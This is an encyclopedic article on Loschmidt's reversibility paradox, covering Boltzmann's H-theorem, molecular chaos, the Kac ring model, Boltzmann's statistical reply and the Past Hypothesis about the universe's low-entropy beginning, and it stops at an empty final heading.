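# Loschmidt's reversibility paradox and the origin of the thermodynamic arrow of time

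## The H-theorem and Loschmidt's objection

Loschmidt's reversibility paradox is the apparent conflict between the second law of thermodynamics and the mechanics of the particles that make up matter. Under the second law, the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Entropy is roughly a measure of how far a system has run down. A hot block and a cold block in contact, for example, always end up at the same lukewarm temperature, and their total entropy is then higher than when they started. Physicists call this one-way pattern the thermodynamic arrow of time. The mechanics of the particles has no such direction. In 1876 the Austrian physicist Josef Loschmidt pointed out that a law of ever-increasing entropy therefore cannot follow from that mechanics alone. He was objecting to a theorem that his friend Ludwig Boltzmann had published in 1872. Boltzmann's reply relied on probability, and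 it has an odd implication about the past that physicists and philosophers still debate, some of them by appealing to the origin of the universe.

Stating the conflict precisely requires two levels of description. The microstate of a gas is the exact position and velocity of every particle. Its macrostate is the set of all microstates that look the same on a large scale, for example in temperature and density, so each macrostate contains an enormous number of microstates. The laws of mechanics govern microstates and are time-reversal invariant, meaning that if a motion is allowed, so is the same motion run backwards with the velocities reversed. Maes (2025), in *What is Nonequilibrium?*, illustrates this with a ball that falls to the ground. If the ball is launched upwards with the opposite velocity, it retraces its path under the same gravity. Someone watching a film of either motion could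 not tell whether it was being played forwards or backwards.

### Boltzmann's theorem of 1872

Boltzmann wanted to show that a gas, whatever state it starts in, must approach equilibrium. He modeled the gas as identical hard spheres in a container with perfectly elastic walls, dilute enough that only collisions between two molecules at a time matter. He described it by a function f(v), the relative number of molecules with velocity v, and worked out how collisions change f instead of following each molecule. James Clerk Maxwell had already found that in equilibrium f(v) = A exp(−Bv²), where A and B are constants.

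From f Boltzmann computed a single number:

H = ∫ f(v) ln f(v) d³v

H is large when the molecules' velocities fall within a narrow range and small when they spread over a wide one. Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised a toy gas in 1912 that illustrates this. Its particles all have the same speed and can move in only four directions, so the integral becomes a sum, H = Σ fᵢ ln fᵢ, where fᵢ is the number of particles moving in direction i. If 100 particles all move in the same direction, H is 100 ln 100, or about 461. If 25 move in each direction, H is at its minimum of 100 ln 25, or about 322.

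The H-theorem is the claim that

dH/dt ≤ 0

at all times, with equality once f has Maxwell's form. Up to a constant factor, −H then behaves as entropy should. This was a real extension of the concept, since thermodynamics had defined entropy only for systems in equilibrium. Boltzmann went further. He wrote that the gas "must necessarily approach the form found by Maxwell" and called the result "an analytical proof of the Second Law".

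That description does not quite fit what he had derived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004), the link between the theorem and the second law is indirect. The second law as Boltzmann knew it concerned bodies that exchange heat in cyclic processes, but his gas sits in a sealed container and exchanges none. The theorem also covers every moment of the approach to equilibrium, which the second law does not describe.

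Historians dispute whether Boltzmann meant the word "necessarily". Martin Klein found no sign in the 1872 paper that Boltzmann conceived of exceptions. Jan von Plato has argued that Boltzmann knew of them all along, citing a passage about molecules that all start on one straight line and bounce back and forth along it for ever. But that passage concerns an extension of the theorem to gases that start out unevenly distributed. For the uniform gas of the main theorem, Klein's reading seems better, and Boltzmann's contemporaries read the paper the same way. The colleagues who recommended him to the Prussian Academy of Sciences in 1888 listed as his main achievement the proof that a gas must approach Maxwell's distribution from any initial state.

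To prove the theorem, Boltzmann assumed that no external forces act, that every direction of motion is equally common at the start, and that the gas is uniform throughout the container. Brown and Myrvold (2008) observe in *Boltzmann's H-theorem, its limitations, and the birth of (fully) statistical mechanics* that uniformity rules out the familiar example of a gas that starts in one corner of its box and spreads out. Boltzmann also needed a rule for how many collisions of each kind take place. He introduced it without a name and with hardly any argument, remarking that the result was so simple one might almost call it self-evident.

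### Loschmidt's remark

Loschmidt had no quarrel with atoms. He had used the theory of gases to obtain the first reasonable estimate of the size of molecules, as Bader and Parker recount in *Joseph Loschmidt, Physicist and Chemist* (2001). He had taught Boltzmann, and became his colleague in Vienna and a lifelong friend. What he disliked was a particular prediction. Maxwell and Boltzmann had both concluded that a column of gas in equilibrium under gravity has the same temperature at every height. Loschmidt thought it should be colder at the top, because a molecule that rises does work against gravity and loses speed on the way. (Maxwell and Boltzmann were right. Slow molecules never reach the upper layers at all, so those that arrive there started out faster than average, and in equilibrium the two effects cancel.)

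The famous objection appears in Loschmidt's 1876 paper as an aside to this quarrel. He warned against claiming that a gas that has reached a stationary state can stay in it forever. In his example, a single atom is moving and all the others lie at rest on the bottom of the container. Collisions share out the energy, and after some time τ the gas reaches the stationary state. If all the velocities then suddenly reverse, the gas will still look stationary for a good while. But the stationary state will gradually decay, and after a further time τ one atom will again have all the kinetic energy while the rest lie on the bottom. Loschmidt added that the same must happen in any system "when the velocities of all its elements are reversed".

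He was not the first to see the difficulty. Maxwell knew by 1874 that the H-theorem was hard to reconcile with reversible mechanics, and William Thomson, the later Lord Kelvin, published a defence of the second law against the same worry in that year. Nor does Loschmidt's example meet the conditions of the 1872 theorem, since his gas is subject to gravity and starts out anything but uniform. It is the general remark at the end that does the damage. Applied to Boltzmann's own gas, it amounts to the following argument:

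1. If a motion of the gas obeys the laws of mechanics, so does the same motion run backwards with all velocities reversed.
2. Reversing every velocity leaves H unchanged, because H depends only on how many molecules have each velocity and the integral runs over all velocities alike.
3. There is some motion along which H falls, say from H₀ at the start to a lower value H₁ after a time τ.
4. Therefore a gas that starts from the end of that motion, with its velocities reversed, begins at H₁ and after a time τ has reached the higher value H₀.
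5. Therefore dH/dt ≤ 0 does not hold for every motion of the gas.

A defender of the theorem cannot easily escape this objection. Rejecting time-reversal invariance would mean rejecting the mechanics from which Boltzmann claimed to derive his result, and denying that H ever falls would limit the theorem to gases already in equilibrium, where H is constant.

One can take Loschmidt's argument a little further than he did. In Boltzmann's gas, equal numbers of molecules move in every direction, so f depends only on their speeds, which reversal does not change. The gas therefore has the same f before and after reversal. Yet H is about to keep falling, or at least stay low, in the original gas, and about to rise in the reversed one. The equation from which Boltzmann derived the theorem, now known as the Boltzmann equation, determines the rate of change of f from f alone. No equation of that kind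 can be correct for both gases, so they must differ in some feature of the microstate that f leaves out.

Loschmidt's objection refutes the H-theorem as a claim about all initial states, since a single counterexample is enough for that. It does not refute the weaker claim that H falls for most of the states a gas might be in. Reversing the molecules' velocities turns each H-lowering motion into an H-raising one, but this does not show how common the resulting states are among all those with the same f. Boltzmann used this gap in his statistical reply of 1877. The objection also gives no reason to doubt the second law as a summary of experience, because nobody has a way to reverse the velocity of every molecule in a jar of gas.

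### Where the asymmetry came in

The algebra in Boltzmann's derivation is correct, so if its conclusion is false of the reversed gas, one of its assumptions must be false of that gas too. The laws of mechanics are the same in both directions of time. Reversal also preserves the gas's uniformity and its lack of a preferred direction, so the false assumption must be the rule for counting collisions.

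In a short time, each molecule with velocity v₁ sweeps out a small cylinder relative to the molecules with velocity v₂, and any v₂ molecule inside the cylinder will strike it. Boltzmann took the number of such collisions to be proportional to f(v₁)f(v₂). This is correct provided that v₂ molecules are as dense inside those cylinders as elsewhere in the gas, which means that particles about to collide have uncorrelated velocities. Physicists call this assumption molecular chaos, or *Stosszahlansatz*, German for "assumption about the number of collisions". Maxwell had relied on it in 1867 and, like Boltzmann, said little about it.

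A short calculation is enough to show how much hangs on it. A collision turns velocities v₁ and v₂ into new velocities v₁′ and v₂′, and there is an inverse collision that turns v₁′ and v₂′ into v₁ and v₂. Write a for the product f(v₁)f(v₂) and b for the product f(v₁′)f(v₂′). Each direct collision changes H by an amount proportional to ln b − ln a, and each inverse collision changes it by the same amount with the opposite sign. Given molecular chaos, direct collisions occur at a rate Ka and inverse ones at a rate Kb, where K is a positive constant that depends on the geometry of the impact. Together they change H at a rate proportional to

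K(a − b)(ln b − ln a)

If a is larger than b, the first bracket is positive and the second negative. If b is larger, the signs swap, so the product is never positive. Summing over all kinds of collision gives dH/dt ≤ 0.

If velocities are instead assumed to be uncorrelated just *after* a collision, the two rates swap. Direct collisions end with v₁′ and v₂′, so they now occur at the rate Kb, and inverse ones occur at the rate Ka. The expression becomes K(b − a)(ln b − ln a), which is never negative, so by the same reasoning H can never fall. The theorem's direction therefore comes entirely from assuming that velocities are uncorrelated before collisions rather than after them.

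The H-theorem's assumption of molecular chaos has a direction in time, but no one said so in print for more than twenty years. In 1894 the Dublin mathematician E. P. Culverwell, who had independently discovered the reversibility problem, wrote to *Nature* and asked, "Will some one say exactly what the H theorem proves?" He insisted that a valid proof had to include "some assumptions about averages, probability, or irreversibility." In the debate that followed, S. H. Burbury and G. H. Bryan identified molecular chaos as that assumption.

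The choice to treat molecules as uncorrelated before a collision, rather than after it, is hard to justify without assuming the kind of asymmetry between past and future that the theorem was meant to explain. Two molecules that have never met have had no chance to become correlated, whereas two that have just collided have, but this reasoning takes for granted that correlations result from earlier encounters and never precede later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the difficulty as one of avoiding a double standard, and concludes that neither mechanics nor probability theory can supply the preference. That seems right, and it is why the diagnosis of 1894 did not close the subject. Modern derivations of the Boltzmann equation still require the assumption, though only at the initial moment.

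The diagnosis explains what goes wrong in Loschmidt's gas. Dekkers and Landsman (2025), in *Irreversibility and randomness*, quote the mathematician Harold Grad, who in 1958 identified the exceptions to molecular chaos as, roughly, the pairs of molecules that have recently collided. While the gas runs forward, these pairs are flying apart. In a thin gas they are very unlikely to meet again soon, so their correlation doesn't affect the count of collisions. Reversing the velocities puts exactly these pairs on course to collide.

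### The Kac ring

Nobody can write these correlations down for a real gas, but in the late 1950s the mathematician Mark Kac invented a model simple enough that one can. It consists of a ring of sites, say 10,000, each holding a ball that is either black or white. Edges join neighbouring sites, and 1,000 of the 10,000 edges, chosen at random, carry a marker that never moves. At each step every ball moves one site clockwise, changing colour if it crosses a marked edge and keeping its colour otherwise.

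The microstate consists of the positions of the markers, the colour of every ball and the direction of turning. One can take the macrostate to be the number of black balls or, equivalently, the colour imbalance m, which is the number of black balls minus the number of white balls, all divided by 10,000. The rule is deterministic and reversible. If the ring is turned anticlockwise, every ball goes back over the edges it has crossed, undoing its colour changes one at a time.

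Start with all the balls black, so that m = 1. On the first step 1,000 balls cross a marked edge and turn white, which leaves 9,000 black and gives m = 0.8. To go further without tracking each ball, assume that colour and markers are uncorrelated, so that 10% of the black balls and 10% of the white balls are about to cross a marker. This is the ring's version of molecular chaos. On the second step 900 black balls then turn white and 100 white balls turn black. That makes 8,200 black balls and m = 0.64. Each step multiplies the imbalance by 0.8, and in general

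m(t) = (1 − 2 × 0.1)ᵗ = 0.8ᵗ

After ten steps m is about 0.11, with roughly 5,537 black balls and 4,463 white, so the ring has gone most of the way from all black to an equal mix.

For most placements of the markers this is close to what really happens, with an error after ten steps of about 0.02. It is not what happens for every placement. If all 1,000 markers sit side by side, nearly every ball has crossed either no markers or ten of them by the tenth step, and ten colour changes bring a ball back to black. The imbalance is then 0.998. Even with well-scattered markers the decay cannot go on for ever, because after 10,000 steps each ball has crossed all 1,000 markers, an even number, and the ring is entirely black again. (Ernst Zermelo's recurrence objection of 1896 turned on a return of this kind.)

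If we stop the ring after ten steps and turn it anticlockwise, ten steps later every ball is black and m = 1. The formula, which closely matched the exact dynamics for the first ten steps, instead gives m as about 0.01. The assumption that 10% of each colour are about to cross a marker does not depend on which way the ring turns, so under the formula the imbalance should keep shrinking by a factor of 0.8 a step.

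The reason is that a ball's colour is a record of the edges behind it. Since all the balls started black, a ball is white after ten steps exactly when an odd number of the last ten edges it crossed carried markers. Its colour has no connection with the edge that lies ahead in the clockwise direction, which it has not yet crossed. On average over random placements of the markers, the numbers after ten steps are these:

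| | White balls (4,463) | Black balls (5,537) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked edge ahead, clockwise | 446 (10%) | 554 (10%) |
| Marked edge just crossed | 567 (12.7%) | 433 (7.8%) |

If the ring keeps turning clockwise, the upper row applies and the assumption holds. The lower row applies if the ring turns back. On the first anticlockwise step, 567 white balls turn black and only 433 black balls turn white. The number of black balls rises to 5,671 and m rises to 0.134, whereas the formula gives a fall to 0.086. The correlation then grows stronger with every step. When one step remains, all 1,000 white balls have a marked edge in front of them and no black ball does.

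The ring is a poor model of a gas in other respects. Its balls never affect one another, the markers are fixed, and Maes warns that a model with only one macroscopic quantity cannot explain how a real gas reaches thermal equilibrium. But it reproduces Loschmidt's point exactly, and it also gives a first idea of how unusual the reversed state is. If 4,463 white and 5,537 black balls were placed on the ring at random, without regard to the markers, about 446 white balls would have a marked edge behind them, with a standard deviation of about 15. The reversed ring has 567, which is eight standard deviations higher, and this count reflects the correlation with only one edge out of the ten.

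## Boltzmann's statistical reply

Boltzmann answered Loschmidt in a few pages of an 1877 paper. He accepted that H would rise in some gases, as Loschmidt had described, but argued that the initial states leading to this are so rare that nobody will ever come across one. H would therefore be almost certain to fall, though it would not have to. A longer paper later that year gave a method for counting the states.

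### The argument of the first paper

In his reply, which Gallavotti (2018) translates in *Ergodicity*, Boltzmann first grants the objection. He argues that because reversal leaves the forces between the particles unchanged, whether the second law holds must depend on the initial conditions, and he extends this conclusion to the whole universe.

Boltzmann agrees with all this, yet he calls the argument an "interesting sophism", which has puzzled many readers. Darrigol (2021), in *Boltzmann's reply to the Loschmidt paradox*, endorses a reading by the philosopher Lawrence Sklar that removes the apparent contradiction. On this reading, Boltzmann accepts that some initial states lead to violations of the second law, but thinks it is a mistake to conclude that explaining the law requires a specially chosen initial state.

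Boltzmann considers a large number of elastic spheres in a closed container. They start out denser on the right than on the left, and by a later time t₁ they have mixed almost evenly. If their velocities were then reversed, they would separate again, so no proof can show that every initial state leads to an even mixture. An even mixture is probable only because many more arrangements are even than uneven. Any particular even arrangement is no more probable than any particular uneven one, just as the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 are as likely to come up in a lottery as any other five.

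Boltzmann then uses Loschmidt's reversal to support his own argument. The states that become uneven after a time t₁ are the velocity-reversed descendants of uneven states, so there are no more of them than there are uneven states. Since even states are vastly more numerous, most initial states must lead to an even mixture. The limit on the number of states that become uneven relies on Liouville's theorem, by which a set of microstates keeps the same total volume as it evolves. Boltzmann does not state the theorem here, but Darrigol points out that Boltzmann had used special cases of it since 1868. Mixed oxygen and nitrogen could in principle separate within a month, with pure oxygen at the top of the container, but in practice one can treat this as impossible.

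This argument has a gap. It shows that most of all the gas's microstates lead to an even mixture, but a real experiment starts from an uneven macrostate, which contains only a tiny fraction of them. The counting does not rule out that every microstate in that fraction is an exception. For example, a gas confined to the left half of a box by a partition never spreads, yet the arrangements with every molecule on the left are the same tiny fraction of all arrangements whether or not the partition is removed. Ernst Zermelo made the general point in 1896, arguing that probabilities alone determine nothing about how a system evolves. Boltzmann lacked the further result about the motion that his argument needed.

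### Counting microstates

The second paper of 1877 begins with a fictitious gas whose molecules can have only the energies 0, ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on. Boltzmann distinguishes a "complexion", which specifies the energy of each individual molecule, from a "distribution of states", which specifies only how many molecules have each energy. These correspond to microstate and macrostate. If n₀ of the N molecules have energy 0, n₁ have energy ε, and so on, the number of complexions is

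W = N! / (n₀! n₁! n₂! …)

Seven molecules can share seven units of energy in 1,716 ways, or complexions. In 7 of these one molecule has all the energy, and in only 1 does every molecule have one unit. The distribution with the most complexions has three molecules with no energy, two with one unit, one with two units and one with three. It accounts for 420 complexions, about a quarter of the total. When the number of molecules is large, the distributions close to the one with the most complexions account for nearly all of them.

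For a realistic gas, Boltzmann divided the possible positions and velocities of a molecule into small cells and looked for the distribution with the largest W at a fixed total energy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he first made the cells equal in energy and got the wrong answer. He recovered Maxwell's distribution when he used cells of equal size in position and momentum. Counting microstates equally therefore has a definite meaning only once the variables are specified. The best argument for position and momentum is that, by Liouville's theorem, volumes in those variables are conserved as the system evolves, so the count does not change merely because time passes. This makes the choice natural, but it does not prove that the probability of an initial state lying in a region is proportional to the region's volume.

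The count also explains the meaning of H, which falls as the number of microstates, W, rises. For large numbers, ln W is approximately N ln N − Σ nᵢ ln nᵢ, and the last sum is H for the Ehrenfests' toy gas of 100 particles moving in four directions. When all the particles move in the same direction, H is 461 and ln W is 0. When 25 move in each direction, H is 322 and the formula gives ln W as 139. The exact value is 132, and the relative error shrinks as N grows.

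The modern form of the result is the Boltzmann entropy,

S = k log W

where W is the volume of microstates in the system's macrostate, log is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The logarithm is there because the microstates of two separate systems multiply while their entropies add. The formula is on Boltzmann's tombstone, though he never wrote it in this form. To turn volumes into predictions one also needs the statistical postulate, the rule that, given a macrostate, all its microstates are equally probable.

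In this theory, equilibrium is the largest macrostate, and a gas can occasionally leave it, whereas in Boltzmann's 1872 theory a gas that reached equilibrium stayed there. His counting treats each molecule's energy as independent of where the others are, which is strictly true only of an ideal gas. Although Boltzmann announced that his main goal was to connect probability with the second law, the paper contains almost nothing about how a gas moves from one macrostate to another.

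Historians disagree about whether Boltzmann changed his mind in 1877. Martin Klein and Jos Uffink think he did. Badino (2011), in *Mechanistic slumber vs. statistical insomnia*, argues that there was "no abrupt statistical turn", and Jan von Plato also sees continuity. Part of the disagreement is over the word "probability". Boltzmann used it freely in 1872, but then it meant the share of molecules with a given velocity, or the share of time a molecule spends with that velocity. In 1877 he assigned probabilities to states of the entire gas, as he had done once before, in 1868. But his claim did change, as Klein and Uffink hold, because he now allowed exceptions to the H-theorem. Darrigol concedes the first paper's imprecise language and unproven assumptions but still finds in it "the essentials of a correct, insightful interpretation". Boltzmann did not keep to that interpretation. In 1887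 he answered the same objection with a different argument, that a reversed gas also reaches equilibrium eventually, and in the 1890s he went back to counting collisions.

### A gas released from half a box

Suppose N molecules of an ideal gas occupy the left half of a box, and someone removes the partition. Each molecule now has twice the room and the same range of velocities as before. The volume of available microstates therefore doubles N times over, and the entropy rises by

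ΔS = k ln 2ᴺ = Nk ln 2

For N = 10²², roughly the number of molecules in a little under half a litre of air, this is 0.096 joules per kelvin. Ordinary thermodynamics gives the same figure.

By time t₁ the gas has spread out, and each microstate it could have had in the left half has evolved into a microstate of the spread-out gas. By Liouville's theorem, these microstates occupy the same phase-space volume as before, and reversing their velocities does not change that volume. The microstates that would take the gas back into the left half by retracing its path therefore fill a fraction 2⁻ᴺ of the final macrostate.

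For N = 100 the fraction is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Someone picking a billion microstates at random every second since the Big Bang would have had roughly one chance in 3,000 of picking one in this fraction. For N = 10²² the fraction is about 10 to the power −3 × 10²¹, a decimal that begins with about three thousand billion billion zeros.

### Is the original state just as improbable?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Uffink calls this kind of reply "far from satisfactory". He argues that any reasonable assignment of probabilities should give a microstate and its velocity reversal the same probability. If the reversed gas is improbable enough to ignore, so is the original gas that Loschmidt reversed. One would then have to ignore every gas that is out of equilibrium, and the H-theorem would hold only where H is already constant.

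The half-box figures support Uffink. The microstates with all the gas in the left half make up a fraction 2⁻ᴺ of the microstates in the full box. The states they evolve into as the gas spreads make up the same fraction, as do the reversed versions of those states, so all three sets have the same absolute probability.

The usual answer is that the relevant probability is conditional on the macrostate. For a gas seen in the left half of a box, the question is what most microstates compatible with that macrostate would do. Dekkers and Landsman quote a version by the mathematical physicist Herbert Spohn, who calls a microstate good if it follows the Boltzmann equation for a reasonable time and bad if it does not. Most microstates in the half-box macrostate are good. The gas with its velocities reversed is one of the rare bad microstates in the spread-out macrostate. The half-box macrostate is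 itself improbable, but this does not affect the argument because the experimenter has already prepared it.

This answer meets the objection as Uffink states it, but it relies on three assumptions. The first is the statistical postulate. Mechanics does not guarantee that filling half a box with gas selects its microstates evenly. The second is that the postulate holds at the beginning of the process and not at the end. Once the gas has spread out, and before any reversal, its microstate is very unusual for its macrostate, because only a fraction 2⁻ᴺ of those microstates came from the left half. Applying the postulate at t₁ would therefore imply that the gas had almost certainly never been in the left half. Restricting the postulate to the beginning already distinguishes past from future. The third assumption, missing from Boltzmann's first paper, is that the gas spreads out from most microstates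 in the starting macrostate.

### What mathematicians have proved

Mathematicians can now replace that last assumption with a theorem for a dilute gas of hard spheres. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe the two main results in *Derivation of the Boltzmann Equation from Hard-Sphere Dynamics*. Both concern a limit in which the number of spheres N grows without bound while their diameter d shrinks, with Nd² held constant. In this limit, the share of space the spheres fill shrinks to zero, but each sphere still travels about the same distance between collisions. The spheres' initial positions and velocities are drawn independently from the same distribution f, except that no two spheres may overlap.

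In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that a dilute gas of hard spheres follows the Boltzmann equation, though only for a small fraction of the average time between a sphere's collisions. In air that average is at most a nanosecond. Lanford wrote the state of the gas as a sum over possible collision histories, and the sum converges only for short times. His proof still showed that reversible mechanics and an irreversible equation can both correctly describe the same gas.

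Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma removed the short time limit in 2024. They divided the evolution into many brief steps. At each step they separated the part of the description in which the spheres are still independent, which follows the Boltzmann equation, from the correlations that collisions have produced. They expanded only the correlations, and showed that these remain negligible because spheres with a shared history seldom collide again. The result holds for as long as the Boltzmann equation has a smooth solution, but mathematicians have established such solutions for long times only in special cases, for example when the gas starts close to equilibrium.

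These are theorems about nearly all initial microstates, much like the law of large numbers for coin tosses. As N grows, the share of spheres in any given range of positions and velocities comes arbitrarily close to the Boltzmann equation's prediction, with probability approaching 1. Loschmidt's reversed gases are still possible, but their probability goes to zero.

The theorems do not single out a direction of time. If the spheres start out independent, they are just as independent when their motion is followed backwards, so the same proof applies and H falls again. Harold Grad had already written in 1958 that H can only decrease, "no matter which direction in time we look". To make it rise, one has to choose a state because it is the successor of another unlikely state. Boltzmann had argued similarly in 1895 that if one plots H for a gas over an immense time, the curve stays near its minimum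 and rises only in rare peaks, with high peaks far rarer than low ones. A point well above the minimum is therefore most likely close to the top of a peak, with H lower on both sides.

Everything then depends on the particles being independent at the initial moment, and Dekkers and Landsman regard justifying this assumption as a major open problem. Collisions create correlations between particles, so they cannot be the source of the independence. One textbook defence is that experimenters usually start from a gas in equilibrium, where independence holds, but Dekkers and Landsman reply that every interesting initial state is out of equilibrium. They offer a partial argument from toy models, in which the particles have to start out independent if no particle has a special status and the macroscopic quantities are to obey a law of their own. This explains why physicists need the assumption but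 not why real gases satisfy it, and the argument does not yet extend to hard spheres.

### Reversals in the laboratory and on computers

Physicists have brought a few systems back to an earlier state. In 1950 Erwin Hahn did so with hydrogen nuclei in a liquid. Each nucleus is a tiny magnet that turns about an applied magnetic field, in Hahn's apparatus about 30 million times a second. A radio pulse sets the nuclei turning in step, and together they produce a measurable signal. The field is never perfectly even. If it varies by one part in 100,000 across the sample, the fastest nuclei gain 300 turns a second on the slowest, and within a few milliseconds the nuclei point in all directions and the signal disappears.

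A second pulse after a time τ can bring the signal back. In the simplest version, which came a few years after Hahn's, the pulse flips every nucleus by 180 degrees, so that those ahead are now behind by the same amount. They still turn faster than the others, so at time 2τ they catch up and the signal reappears as a "spin echo". Hahn's own second pulse was a 90-degree turn, which gives a weaker echo. The nuclei in the liquid hardly affect one another, so this resembles reversing the Kac ring more than reversing a gas.

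The return fails if the nuclei drift. A molecule that moves to a place where the field is slightly different no longer turns at its old rate and misses the reunion. The surviving fraction of the echo is

exp(−⅔ γ²G²Dτ³)

where γ is the ratio of a nucleus's turning rate to the field strength, G is how steeply the field varies across the sample and D is the rate of diffusion. For water in a field that varies by 0.01 tesla per metre, about 99% of the signal returns if τ is 10 milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds it is about 25%, and at 100 milliseconds about 0.002%.

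John Orban and André Bellemans carried out Loschmidt's procedure on a computer in 1967. They simulated 100 hard disks that started on a regular grid and moved off in random directions. H fell as the disks collided. After 50 collisions in one case and 100 in another, Orban and Bellemans reversed all the velocities, and H rose again. Each disk had collided only once or twice on average before the reversal, so small errors had little opportunity to grow.

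Small errors in the molecules' motions grow extremely fast in air. A molecule travels about 70 nanometres between collisions, nearly 200 times its own diameter. A slight error in its direction therefore shifts the point where it hits the next molecule, making the error in its rebound direction roughly 200 times larger. At that rate an error of one part in 10²⁰ becomes as large as the angles themselves after about nine collisions, or a little over a nanosecond. An equally small error in a gas that is spreading out would also change its molecules' paths, but the gas would keep spreading because nearly all the neighbouring microstates also lead to spreading.

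## The Past Hypothesis and the low entropy of the early universe

The statistical postulate leads to wrong conclusions about the past of a gas that has already spread out from half a box. The same problem arises well beyond gases, because we don't see most processes begin and have to infer how they began from the present state.

### The retrodiction problem

Suppose a sealed, insulated flask holds water at 20 °C and a half-melted ice cube. Anyone would say that the cube was larger ten minutes ago. This is a retrodiction, an inference from the present state to an earlier one. The following argument implies that it is almost certainly false:

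1. The laws that govern the molecules are time-reversal invariant.
2. Given the flask's present macrostate, all its microstates are equally probable.
3. From nearly all of these microstates, the ice goes on melting.
4. Reversing every velocity turns each microstate into another microstate of the same macrostate, and leaves volumes unchanged.
5. The past of any microstate is the future of its reversed partner, played backwards.
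6. Therefore, in nearly all of these microstates, the ice was smaller ten minutes ago than it is now.

On this reckoning the cube grew by chance out of lukewarm water and has only now begun to melt. To melt, a gram of ice at 273 K takes 334 joules from the water at 293 K. The ice gains 334/273 joules per kelvin of entropy and the water loses 334/293, so total entropy rises by roughly 0.083 joules per kelvin, or 6 × 10²¹ k. The macrostate with one more gram of ice is therefore smaller than the present one by a factor of about e to the power 6 × 10²¹. By Liouville's theorem, the states that evolved from it can fill at most about e to the power −6 × 10²¹ of the present macrostate. The ordinary history, in which the cube has lost a gram, thus has a probability of at most about 10 to the power −2.6 × 10²¹.

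A photograph of the larger cube, apparently taken ten minutes ago, would not help show that the cube was once larger. The photograph is part of the present macrostate too, and the same counting makes it far more likely that its pigments came together by chance than that a camera recorded a real cube. This is also true of memories, fossils, and the laboratory notebooks that support the laws of mechanics. Price and Wharton (2025), in *Taming Entanglement*, compare our position to that of someone who finds a torn scrap of *Hamlet* below a window. The adjoining scrap will probably contain more of the play if the building is a library, but gibberish if it houses monkeys at typewriters. Given only the present macrostate and the statistical postulate, we are in the monkeys' case, and we have no reason to expect the past to match our records.

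Since nobody can accept this, and the laws are not in doubt, we must reject the second premise. Winsberg (2004), in *Can Conditioning on the “Past Hypothesis” Militate Against the Reversibility Objections?*, concludes that the statistical postulate cannot hold of every system at every time. It is difficult to say when it does hold, and why.

### Boltzmann, Zermelo and assumption A

In 1897 Boltzmann wrote that an isolated system found out of equilibrium will almost always pass to a more probable state, whether one follows it forwards or backwards in time. He was answering the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who had attacked his theory the year before.

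Zermelo, in *On a Theorem of Dynamics and the Mechanical Theory of Heat* (1896), started from a theorem that Henri Poincaré had proved for astronomy. If the positions and velocities of a system of particles stay within limits, the system will repeatedly return arbitrarily close to almost any state it starts from. Entropy therefore cannot rise forever, because any increase must be reversed by the time the initial state recurs.

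Boltzmann accepted Poincaré's recurrence theorem and estimated how long a gas would take to return close to its initial state. He assumed 10¹⁸ molecules in a cubic centimetre, moving at 500 metres per second, and counted a velocity as restored if each component came back to within 1 metre per second of its original value. The answer in seconds has trillions of digits. He compared Zermelo to a dice player who decides that his dice are loaded because he has never thrown a thousand ones in a row.

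That removed recurrence as a practical worry, but it did not explain the direction of time. Over a long enough period H rises as often as it falls, yet we always find systems on the way down from a peak. Zermelo replied that the mechanical theory could give this result only by assuming that every system starts at or just past a peak, which was what Boltzmann had set out to prove.

Boltzmann responded by openly making an assumption of this kind. His "assumption A", which he admitted was unprovable, was that the universe, or at least a very large part of it around us, started in a very improbable state and is still in an improbable one. On this assumption, a body that becomes isolated from its surroundings also starts in an improbable state and moves towards more probable ones. As for why the universe started that way, he wrote that "one can never expect that the explanatory principle must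 itself be explained".

Zermelo was right that assumption A builds in the direction of time instead of deriving it. But the assumption concerns only one state of one system, so it does not simply restate the second law, which covers every isolated system. Mechanics and the counting of states are supposed to supply the law's general claim. Boltzmann did not fully commit to assumption A. Later in the same paper he offered the fluctuation hypothesis as an alternative, which needs no special beginning and treats our surroundings as a chance departure from equilibrium.

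### Albert's proposal

The philosopher David Albert gave the assumption of a low-entropy beginning its modern form, and the name "Past Hypothesis", in *Time and Chance* (2000). His proposal combines the ordinary dynamical laws, the Past Hypothesis and the statistical postulate. According to the Past Hypothesis, the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy, which Albert leaves cosmologists to identify. He applies the statistical postulate only once, to that first macrostate.

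This proposal assigns all the probability to the tiny share of the present macrostate's microstates that trace back to the low-entropy beginning. The microstates are therefore no longer equally probable, and the argument about the ice cube loses its second premise. Albert argues that this set of microstates, though unusual, would still behave normally in the future. The microstates from which entropy would fall are scattered in minute clusters all over the macrostate, as are those with a low-entropy past, and there is no reason for the two sets to be correlated. The Kac ring behaves this way as long as it keeps turning clockwise, but for real matter Albert's claim is plausible rather than proved.

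The condition has to cover the whole universe because applying the postulate at any time after the universe began gives a false account of what came before. If we applied it to the flask at noon, when someone dropped the ice in, we would get the afternoon right but would also have to conclude that the ice had formed by chance shortly before noon. Starting from the freezer, or from the factory that built it, would lead to the same mistake about an earlier time. The mistake cannot arise at the beginning of the universe, because there is no earlier time. Hans Reichenbach had suggested applying the postulate separately to each "branch system" at the moment it separates from its surroundings. By Winsberg's account, Albert rejects this because nothing fixes the exact moment of separation, and because he sees no need to assume repeatedly what can be assumed once.

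Ordinary history is meant to connect the Big Bang to a half-melted ice cube. From a smooth, low-entropy beginning, gas collapses into stars, one of them shines on a cooler planet, and people there eventually use some of its energy to run freezers. Given the Past Hypothesis, this is a vastly more probable way to get a half-melted cube than a chance assembly of water molecules, so the cube was probably larger earlier.

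On Albert's account of records, a photograph is evidence about what happened ten minutes ago only if the film was blank beforehand. We usually know about that earlier "ready condition" from other records, which depend on ready conditions of their own. The Past Hypothesis ends this regress by serving as a ready condition for the whole universe. The account is vulnerable because our evidence for the hypothesis also consists of records. Dogramaci (2026) argues that we have no principled justification for believing it unless we accept similar scepticism about the future. Laws with a built-in direction of time might avoid this problem, but he finds it odd to draw a conclusion about physics merely from a wish to escape scepticism.

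### How a smooth universe can have low entropy

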